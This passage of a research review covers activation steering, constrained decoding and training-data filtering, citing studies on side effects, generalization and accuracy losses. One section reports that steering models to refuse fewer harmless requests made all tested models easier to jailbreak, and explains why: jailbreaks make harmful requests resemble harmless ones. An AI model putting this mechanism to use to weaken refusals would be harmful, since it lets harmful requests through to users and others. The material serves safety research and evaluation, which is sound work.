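The researchers flagged the tenth of side effects forecast to be largest. The forecast direction was right in 68% to 78% of these cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity did almost as well on the cases it flagged, at 66% to 75%, and the difference could be due to chance. The new method is more clearly better at ranking which behaviors a vector will affect and at covering behaviors that have no working vector of their own. But the flagged tenth contained only about a fifth of the side effects that turned out to be largest, so developers can use such a forecast to decide what to test first, but not to rule out large side effects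 elsewhere.

Side effects measured in one model may not help much in predicting those in another. Siu and colleagues steered three models to make fewer unsupported or contradictory statements (hallucinations). Depending on the model and method, the models' political answers shifted by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right.

### How far can steering go before abilities suffer?

Siu and colleagues found that steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2% on average, while social behaviors such as sycophancy got worse by up to 76%. Reasoning scores may have changed so little partly because the researchers rejected any steering setting with a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled.

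Raj set explicit limits on the loss of ability. Raj steered seven behaviors up and down in each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the strength that changed the behavior most while keeping losses within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). Raj calls the resulting limit the behavior–capability frontier. A setting passed only if the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval stayed within the allowed loss on every benchmark. Raj then kept the settings fixed and tested them on new questions of the same kinds.

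| Budget | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

A setting passed if the behavior still changed as intended and the losses on all three benchmarks stayed within budget. With a budget of 1 point, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior as intended, so almost all failures came from losing too much ability on the benchmarks. Counting the 32 combinations that had no usable steering strength to begin with, only 9 of 56 met the strictest budget.

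The strictest test partly measures statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes whether an answer is correct on 4% of 1,500 questions, helping as often as it hurts. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the interval for the change is about 1 point below zero, so the setting is close to failing. The rise from 37.5% to 72.7% therefore doesn't mean that most of the failed settings really lowered accuracy by more than a point.

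Raj also tested the 3-point settings on abilities that the budget did not cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%, and more with stronger steering. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Even so, the average loss was over three times the budget, so good scores on three benchmarks are weak evidence of how a model will do on a fourth that tests something else.

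### Strong steering in free-form text

Raj's main tests had the models choose between two answers, so they did not measure how steering affects the models' writing. When the models wrote freely, the sycophancy vectors still worked in both directions, but the hallucination vectors did not. Another model rated the responses for hallucination on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered toward hallucination or away from it.

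In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to change the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of their summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. Moderate strengths changed the topic, sentiment and readability, but not the toxicity. Above a strength of 2, quality fell substantially in every model, though less in larger ones. The models first made up facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Most of the experiments tested no strengths between 2 and 5, so the point where quality breaks down is uncertain.

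Toxicity steering did the most damage, starting at strengths just above 1. The models' safety training counteracted it, and vectors strong enough to overcome this often produced loops of toxic words. Braun and colleagues think large vectors push activations outside the model's normal range. If so, strong steering creates a distribution shift inside the model even when the prompt is ordinary.

They found few side effects on the other properties they measured. This seems to conflict with the cross-effect matrix, but they tracked four properties rather than 67, and the main side effect they found was also asymmetric. Steering one Qwen model toward toxicity made its summaries more negative, while steering its sentiment barely affected toxicity.

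Prompting the models to write in the desired way hardly affected quality, but it changed small models' writing less than steering did. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance between achieving the desired style and preserving quality. Yang and colleagues' results were less favorable to vectors. They compared 23 steering methods on two Gemma 2 models and averaged eleven kinds of side effect. Some activation methods made the models express the chosen concept more strongly than a tailored prompt did, but all of those methods also had larger side effects. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, although some weak steering slightly improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains, which suggests that they came from the vector's content and not merely from disturbing the activations.

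## Does activation steering hold up on unfamiliar inputs?

A steering vector's intended effect often carries over to new prompts and languages, though less reliably than average scores suggest. Related safeguards carry over less reliably still. In the most direct test so far, researchers steered four models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests, but all four became easier to jailbreak.

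### Vectors that work only on average

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) applied contrastive activation addition to 40 behaviors in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each test question had two possible answers, only one of which matched the behavior. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, the researchers subtracted the other answer's logit from the matching answer's logit, then fitted a line to the results. They call its slope steerability. For example, if the difference rises from −1 without steering to 1 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

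The averages hid large differences between questions. For several behaviors, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions, and steering barely changed many behaviors. This was partly because the vectors moved the models more easily toward one answer letter than the other, even though the researchers had randomized whether the target answer was labeled A or B. The favored letter varied with the behavior. A vector can therefore fail even on questions like those used to make it.

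Tan and colleagues then changed the prompts, adding instructions to show more or less of the behavior. The behaviors that were easiest to steer with the original prompts mostly remained the easiest, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but average steerability fell, especially for Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts that drew similar behavior from the unsteered model. This is inconvenient because developers often want to steer a model toward something it does not normally do.

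### Predicting which vectors will work

The same behaviors tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, which suggests that steerability depends largely on the behavior or the data used to represent it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied this across 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B and measured how closely the differences between paired activations align with their average, which is the steering vector.

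Suppose there are two differences, (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each of them. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the vector captures little of what distinguishes the texts in either pair. Steering effects were larger and reversals fewer for behaviors with higher agreement, and also for behaviors whose two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector.

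Better training data may not help much. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with added instructions or examples of the behavior. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. About 150 pairs were enough to compute a stable vector for most behaviors, so a shortage of examples was probably not the main problem either. Braun argues that some behaviors do not correspond to a single direction in the activations, so adding a fixed vector cannot control them reliably.

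Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = ‖v‖² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector, and V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances of the activations within each group. The ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. Part of this correlation may be automatic, because a longer vector changes the activations more at the same strength setting. But Braun's measure of agreement, which ignores length, predicted steerability almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 depending on the model.

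Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known true direction. In these, the ratio closely tracked how well the computed vector recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91). In the language models, however, they tested each vector on held-out questions from the dataset that produced it. A developer can use the ratio to identify vectors that are unlikely to work at all, but the study does not show whether it predicts how well a working vector will transfer.

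### One strength for every condition

A company that uses a steering vector would probably set the vector's strength once and keep it, whatever users type. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested vectors this way, choosing the strength that worked best on a separate set of ordinary questions and then leaving it unchanged.

Their fullest results cover steering toward refusal in four models with two methods, contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention (ITI). ITI takes its direction from a classifier trained to separate the two groups of activations. The score is the average probability the model gives to the refusing answer. There are two possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.5.

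Ding and colleagues required steering to give strong and consistent control on ordinary questions, lower general ability by no more than 2 points, and keep at least 80% of the ordinary score in the worst of six altered conditions. Steering raised the refusal score in all eight combinations of model and method, but none met the requirement for control. For example, Llama 2 7B reached 0.77 but gained only 0.12, short of the required 0.15. Contrastive activation addition met the ability requirement in all four models, and ITI met it in none. Only one combination kept 80% of its ordinary score in the worst altered condition. The table shows how much of the ordinary score remained in each altered condition, from the worst combination to the best.

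| Change | Share of ordinary refusal score |
|---|---|
| Vector made from 10% of the data | 98–104% |
| Model told that it is taking part in an evaluation | 92–117% |
| Answers labeled 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 92–105% |
| Questions translated into Chinese | 85–103% |
| Added rule to take the side of humans and never coordinate with other AIs | 77–103% |
| Questions encoded as strings of letters and digits | 64–83% |

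Encoding the questions lowered every score to between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing would give. These fairly small models may have been unable to read the encoded questions. Ding and colleagues do not report how the unsteered models did in the altered conditions, so we cannot attribute the drop to steering. Gemma 7B with contrastive activation addition was the only combination that met the third requirement, but it also fell to guessing level. It kept 83% of its score only because its ordinary score, 0.58, was the lowest of the eight.

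The translation results have the same problem. Contrastive activation addition raised Llama 2 13B's refusal score from 0.67 to 0.75 in English, and the steered model scored 0.67 in Chinese. This counts as keeping 89% of the steered English score, but it only equals the English score without steering. The vector may have had no effect in Chinese, or it may have raised a Chinese score that started out lower.

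The multilingual tests by Yang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because they include an unsteered baseline in each language. They are better evidence that a vector can still have its intended effect in another language, although the steering aimed to include a concept in an answer, not to cause refusals.

Steering may transfer less well when the subject changes as well as the wording. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering's gains on a benchmark did not extend to wider cultural contexts, while prompting had a broader effect. A form of preference training also failed to transfer, so the problem was not unique to activation steering. On held-out questions that had not needed correction, steering changed the models' answer probabilities about five times as much as prompting did.

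Some newer methods do better. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes one that made three models more truthful on the benchmark it was trained for, while keeping their accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics close to unsteered levels. However, these tests measured the models' abilities and did not check whether their safeguards still worked.

### Three kinds of specificity

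Goyal and Daumé tested safeguards directly. They call steering specific if it changes only the behavior it targets, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities. Control specificity means a closely related behavior stays the same on ordinary inputs. Robust specificity means this related behavior also stays the same when the inputs shift. None of the 12 earlier works on steering they reviewed tested robust specificity.

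The main task was to reduce over-refusal. The related behavior was refusing harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreaks. The experiments used four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, 256 training examples, and another 100 examples to choose the steering strength and where in the model to steer.

The researchers compared five methods. Difference in means is the basic way to make a steering vector, and a linear probe takes its direction from a classifier, as ITI does. To make a supervised steering vector (SSV), they adjust the vector itself until the model gives a high probability to the example answers. ReFT-r1 combines the objectives of the probe and the SSV.

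The fifth method, partial orthogonalization, tries to separate mistaken refusals from justified ones. It uses two directions. The direction *f* runs from the average activations for ordinary harmless requests to those for harmless requests that look harmful. The direction *t* runs from ordinary harmless requests to truly harmful ones. With *t* scaled to length 1, the method computes

w = f − λ(f · t)t

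If λ is 1, this removes all of the overlap with *t*. For example, if *f* is (2, 1) and *t* is (0, 1), then *w* is (2, 0). The method scales *w* to length 1 and replaces the activations *h* with *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*, which removes their component along *w*. Since *w* is perpendicular to *t* in this example, the activations' component along *t* stays the same.

Goyal and Daumé took reasonable precautions with the other four methods. They added harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples to try to protect justified refusals. They also chose each steering strength to increase compliance with harmless requests while limiting compliance with harmful ones.

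### Safe on plain requests, weaker against jailbreaks

Steering increased compliance with harmless requests, as intended. Compliance rose in all 20 combinations of model and method on held-out requests similar to the training examples, and in 18 of the 20 on a harder collection from another source. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although SSV lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU from 62% to 33%.

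To test safety, the researchers combined each of 25 existing jailbreak texts with each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 inputs. A separate model trained to detect harmful content evaluated the answers. In the table, a safety score of 1 is best, and each range spans the scores of the five methods.

| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Change from steering | Jailbreaks, unsteered | Change from steering |
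|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Safety against jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations, although the smallest drop, 0.05 for SSV on Qwen, was not statistically significant. Goyal and Daumé report a drop of 35% to 55% for the largest model, relative to its unsteered score of 0.55, which was already poor.

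Partial orthogonalization raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance on the harder harmless requests from 43% to 100%. It lowered safety by only 0.03 on plain harmful requests but by 0.25 against jailbreaks, so a developer who tested only plain requests could easily have missed the larger drop.

The precautions did not prevent the loss of safety against jailbreaks. On Llama 3.1 8B, safety fell by 0.27 to 0.32 without the added refusal examples, and not much less with them. Partial orthogonalization did less damage than difference in means on every model, but the difference was only 0.03 to 0.06.

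### Why jailbreaks benefit from the push

To look for an explanation, Goyal and Daumé reduced the models' layer 20 activations to two dimensions and plotted them for each kind of request. Harmful requests inside jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. This makes sense, since a jailbreak works by making a harmful request seem acceptable. A vector that pushes the model to comply with harmless requests that look suspicious may therefore also push it to comply with disguised harmful ones.

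A simplified example shows how this can happen without affecting plain requests. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal danger score is above 0. A plain harmful request scores 3, while a harmful request in a jailbreak and a harmless request that looks harmful both score 0.5. Steering lowers every score by 1. The model now answers the harmless request, as intended, but it also answers the jailbreak, because both score −0.5. It still refuses the plain harmful request, which scores 2.

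The same idea could explain why partial orthogonalization helps so little. It protects a direction computed from openly harmful requests, and disguised requests may activate that direction only weakly.

The evidence for this account is only suggestive. A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in thousands of activations, so requests that look close together in it may still differ in whatever determines refusal. Goyal and Daumé do not report whether the jailbreaks closest to harmless requests were the ones that began to succeed after steering, which would be a more direct test.

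One of their own results also fits the account poorly. SSV reduced Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the harder harmless requests by 21 percentage points, yet safety against jailbreaks still fell by 0.19. If steering simply made the model readier to comply with anything that looked borderline, compliance with those harmless requests should have risen too, so some of the damage may have another cause.

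It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from activation steering itself. The goal was to make the models refuse less, and a prompt or fine-tuning with the same goal might weaken their resistance to jailbreaks just as much. The study did not compare steering with either. It also did not test any model above 8 billion parameters, and larger models might distinguish disguised harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly.

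### The same failure without refusal

Goyal and Daumé's second task shows that the problem extends beyond refusal. They steered the same models to answer from a supplied text even when it contradicts what the models learned in training. For example, Arkansas won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship, but the researchers altered the text to name Duke as the winner, so the steered model should answer "Duke" when asked who won.

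The related behavior is answering from memory when the text does not help. The researchers tested control specificity with no text, and robust specificity with a text on a similar subject that does not answer the question, such as one about the 1996 championship. The model should answer "Arkansas" in both cases.

Steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on altered texts from 35% to between 52% and 57%. When the model was given no text, steering left its accuracy close to the original 49%. When the text was irrelevant, steering lowered accuracy from 46% to between 21% and 25%. Accuracy with irrelevant texts also fell for every method on the other models. On Qwen2.5 7B, ReFT-r1 reduced it from 25% to about 1%.

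Lower refusal cannot explain these results, because the task does not involve refusal. But the two tasks share a weakness as tests of specificity, because the shifted inputs in both tend to elicit too much of the behavior the vector promotes, which is compliance in one task and reliance on supplied text in the other. The results show that steering can push a behavior too far on inputs the developer did not consider, even when it looks precise on familiar ones, but not that steering a model's tone, for example, would make it easier to jailbreak.

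The training examples also did little to teach the models the right limit. In the second task, they included altered texts and questions without a text, but no irrelevant texts. Adding irrelevant texts might help, and Goyal and Daumé mention tuning the vector or its strength on jailbreaks as a natural remedy, but they warn that this may not protect against new attacks. Another option is to steer only when a detector finds that an input needs it, but the detector would then have to recognize disguised requests.

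## Does forcing an output format make answers worse?

Activation steering makes a behavior more or less likely, whereas constrained decoding, a form of decoding-time control, can guarantee that every output follows a required format. Software often needs this guarantee. For example, a calendar program may accept a model's request only if it is written in JSON, a standard notation for labeled data such as {"answer": 14}. The request may also have to follow a schema, which lists the required labels and kinds of value. Researchers disagree about whether enforcing a format lowers accuracy. The answer depends largely on whether the model can reason freely before the format applies.

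### How masking changes the probabilities

Before the model picks each token, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which researchers call masking, and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. Classifier-guided methods such as GeDi also change these probabilities, but they don't guarantee a format.

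Suppose a model starts its output with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and the format allows both. Without masking, the model produces a valid output 10% of the time after A and 90% after B. The table compares masking with resampling, which means generating whole outputs until one is valid.

| Method | Valid output with A | Valid output with B | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
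| Masking | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Resampling until valid | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 |

Resampling keeps the model's own preference among valid outputs, which is six to one for B. Masking reverses it, because the program lets the model choose A and only then forces it to continue validly. In general, for an output *y* of *n* tokens that fits the format,

masked probability of *y* = p(*y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

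where p(*y*) is the original probability and each Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at that step. The product is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Since no Z is greater than 1, masking never lowers the probability of a valid output, as Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive the same formula but emphasize that the divisor varies between outputs, so masking can favor the wrong one.

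If B is the right answer, masking raises the chance of a correct, valid output from 36% to 40%. But it lowers the share of valid outputs that are correct from 86% to 40%. A developer who can discard invalid outputs and resample would do better without masking, though resampling becomes slow when valid outputs are rare.

### A disputed finding from 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions hurt reasoning. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75% when it answered in ordinary text, 65% when the prompt asked for JSON and 49% when the prompt also specified a schema. These losses came from instructions alone, without masking.

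Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, a setting that some companies offer for producing valid JSON. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in this mode always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. But on classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat ordinary text. They suggest that it helped there by narrowing the possible answers.

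In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the finding on behalf of .txt, a company that sells constrained-decoding software. One of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote a clearer prompt with a worked example and reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B. Structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The largest gap, 4 points on last letters, is about six of that test's 150 questions, so the rerun is better evidence that a well-designed format does little harm than that it helps.

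### Wrong answers in valid form

Enforcing a format can also make errors harder to notice. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 artificial problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The table compares asking for JSON in the prompt with using masking to enforce a schema that has room only for the answer.

| Outcome | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
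|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in valid format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in valid format | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Masking cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%, but usable correct answers fell by only 1 point, because many of the correct answers without masking were in a form that software could not use. Masking had a larger effect on errors. It turned visible format errors into well-formed wrong answers, which a program that checks only the format would accept. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with masking because it did so badly without it.

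The result of another test is harder to explain. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters converted 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries had a valid format with or without masking, yet masking lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. In one case, the model entered 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Removing invalid outputs cannot cause such a drop, because if the model's outputs are all valid already, the formula above leaves their probabilities unchanged. The decoding software may have enforced narrower rules than the validity check, such as a fixed order of fields, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed with the decoding software, so the software is a plausible cause.

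### Is the prompt or the masking to blame?

Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of describing a format from the effect of masking. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using a plain prompt, a prompt that described a JSON format, and the same JSON prompt with masking. Describing the format lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 9 to 28 points. The largest model's accuracy was 76.0% with the plain prompt, 70.8% with the JSON prompt, and 47.6% with masking added.

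One proposed explanation is that forcing a format causes a distribution shift. A model that would naturally begin "OK, let's solve this" may give an opening brace a probability of only 1%. Masking forces the brace anyway, and the model must continue a text it would rarely have started. At each step, the KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/Z), where Z is the total probability that the original model gives to the allowed tokens. This is about 4.6 when Z is 1% but only 0.1 when Z is 90%, and the divergences add up over the whole output.

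Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Format Tax*. They tested six open models on three reasoning benchmarks in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by only another 1.6. Most formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free-form answers, and correct answers most often became wrong where length changed most. This suggests that a format request can disrupt reasoning even if the program never blocks a token.

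Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues found that automatic matching missed correct mathematical answers written in unfamiliar markup, which exaggerated the losses, so they used a language model to judge those answers. The two groups also tested different models and schemas. Even in Lee and colleagues' results, masking JSON output lowered one small model's MATH-500 score by about 11 points, though it didn't lower the scores of two others. Masking can therefore do substantial harm, but not every model has losses as large as those Reddy and colleagues found.

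### What matched comparisons show

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared masked and unmasked output using the same prompts and required formats. They tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on last-letter tasks with four or eight names. Enforcing only the format left average accuracy the same or higher in all 40 comparisons, as their proof predicts.

Some of the gains come from strict scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if it didn't follow the exact format, even if it was valid JSON inside Markdown code fences. This probably helps explain results such as Gemma 2's rise from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K. A developer could recover many such answers by removing the fences, without changing how the model generates text.

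Gains were more consistent when the program also restricted the possible answers, for example to exactly four letters when the question has four names. When Llama 3 8B reasoned in ordinary text and then answered in JSON, this restriction raised its accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing the JSON format alone did not improve it. The restriction relied on information about the right answer, so the gain does not show that JSON itself improves reasoning.

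Restricting a model's output helps only if the allowed outputs include the right answer. In a small test on film reviews, a Qwen model identified the sentiment correctly 92.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 83.4% when Nguyen and colleagues banned the words "positive" and "negative" and allowed only substitutes such as "favorable" and "disappointing".

Their proof that masking does no harm also treats the model's reasoning as fixed and applies the mask only to the final answer. They conclude that accuracy could rise or fall if the format also constrains the reasoning. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the model can reason freely before the format applies.

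### Reasoning before the format applies

A model can make mistakes when the required format leaves no room for working. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to find x if 3(2x − 1) = 81, with a schema that had room only for the final answer. It gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step. When it wrote a free-form draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14.

In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (January 2026) tested a way to do this in a single response. The model writes freely until it produces the token that would normally end its answer. The program then turns on masking, and the model adds its final answer in JSON. In another version, an opening brace could also turn on masking, which sometimes cut off the reasoning and lowered accuracy on GSM8K by over 30%.

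With the better trigger, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% on GSM8K, compared with 48.9% when the format applied throughout. But the 48.9% comes from earlier work by Tam and colleagues, so differences in prompts could account for much of the gap. The October study's comparison is fairer because the same group ran both versions with masking and the same restrictions on the final answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

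| Model | GSM8K, reasoning inside JSON | GSM8K, reasoning first | Last letters, reasoning inside JSON | Last letters, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8 | 77.8 | 2.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.7 | 86.7 | 43.8 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9 | 91.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.9 | 93.9 | 88.9 | 92.8 |

Reasoning first usually helped, but the benefit ranged from very large to none, and Qwen3 8B did slightly better on the last-letters task when it reasoned inside JSON. The prompts differed because they had to ask for different formats.

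Other ways of delaying the format also help. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with producing the format directly, and worsened it in 2. On MATH-500, Reddy and colleagues' drafts recovered between a third and three quarters of the accuracy lost relative to a plain prompt. The models still lost some accuracy even though they had reasoned before the format applied, so the timing of the format does not explain the whole loss.

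A developer who tests a format only on easy problems may miss a loss of accuracy on harder ones. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to fill in a detailed JSON form with their approach, steps and checks, mostly without masking. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96% on GSM8K with or without the form. On harder competition problems, the form lowered its accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because the model reached the output limit before finishing. Haiku scored 80.7% when Fan asked for the same content in prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the drop. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost no accuracy with the form.

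Length limits do not explain every case. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points on the harder problems even with four times the output allowance. It did worst when Fan forced it to submit its answer through a software tool. In that setup it usually wrote no reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When Fan let the models reason in prose before filling in the form, Haiku regained about 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini about 87%.

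## What is lost when training data or outputs are filtered?

Filters remove text because of its content, whereas constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break a format. Filtering training data changes what the model learns, while filtering finished answers changes only what users receive.

Filters are meant to cause some loss. If a developer removes texts about making viruses more dangerous and the model then fails questions on that subject, the filter has worked. Side effects are losses in other abilities, such as answering school biology questions or recognizing insults. So far, researchers have found larger side effects from filtering toxic language, which appears in all kinds of writing, than from filtering a single technical subject.

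### The cost of removing toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. To study toxicity filters, they scored web documents from C4 with Perspective API, as Welbl and colleagues had done in 2021, and removed those that scored above a threshold. Before each test, they fine-tuned every model on the same training questions, so any consistent difference between the models had to come from pretraining.

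Models pretrained on strictly filtered text generated the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognizing toxicity, which matters for content moderation. The model that recognized toxicity best was trained on data filtered the opposite way, with the 8% of documents that seemed least toxic removed.

Toxicity filters also lowered accuracy on questions unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the percent change relative to a model trained on all of C4. The average covers seven groups of question-answering tests, four of which are shown.

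| Share of C4 kept | Average | Wikipedia | Web | Biomedical | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| 95% | −0.7 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| 86% | −1.2 | −2.1 | −1.4 | −2.9 | +0.1 |
| 76% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −2.4 | −3.3 | −1.1 |
| 61% | −2.7 | −3.8 | −4.4 | −2.5 | −0.3 |

Longpre and colleagues caution that the models may have done worse simply because they had less data, but another of their experiments suggests this is not the whole explanation. When they removed documents that a different classifier rated as low quality, the average was still 0.7% above the unfiltered model's, even with only 46% of C4 left.

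The toxicity filter may do more harm because it removes some good writing. In the collections that Longpre and colleagues studied, documents with high toxicity scores were longer than average and had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. Many books, for example, contain both careful prose and strong language.

### Can toxic training data make a model easier to detoxify?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should judge training data by how the model behaves after steering, not before. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models at each step. Because the amount of clean text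 never changed, a shortage of it cannot explain the results.

Their hypothesis starts from superposition, the crowding that makes some concepts' directions overlap. They measured a concept's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity to any other concept's direction. With *N* directions in *M* dimensions, at least one pair must have a similarity of at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

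Li and colleagues trained a toy network with 12 features in 4 dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of these features reduced their entanglement toward that of the others. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little of it will represent it along a direction shared with unrelated concepts, and steering away from toxicity will disturb those concepts too.

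The researchers then tested the language models with probes that classify text as toxic or harmless from the activations of one attention head (a small component of a layer). Adding 25% 4chan data raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it produced more heads with very accurate probes. This matters because the researchers used inference-time intervention to steer only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

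The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is the Perspective API score, on a scale from 0 to 100. Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen prompts, clean | ToxiGen prompts, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
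| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. When both were given the same steering or the same prompt, it was less toxic. But medium and strong steering damaged its language more than the clean model's. Strong steering multiplied its perplexity by about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the clean model, so it is fairer to compare the models at settings that do similar damage.

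On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, the 4chan model keeps a clear advantage in this comparison. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave lower toxicity than strong steering of the clean model, at a much lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappears. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar toxicity (14.3 and 13.3) at similar losses (2.85 and 2.88).

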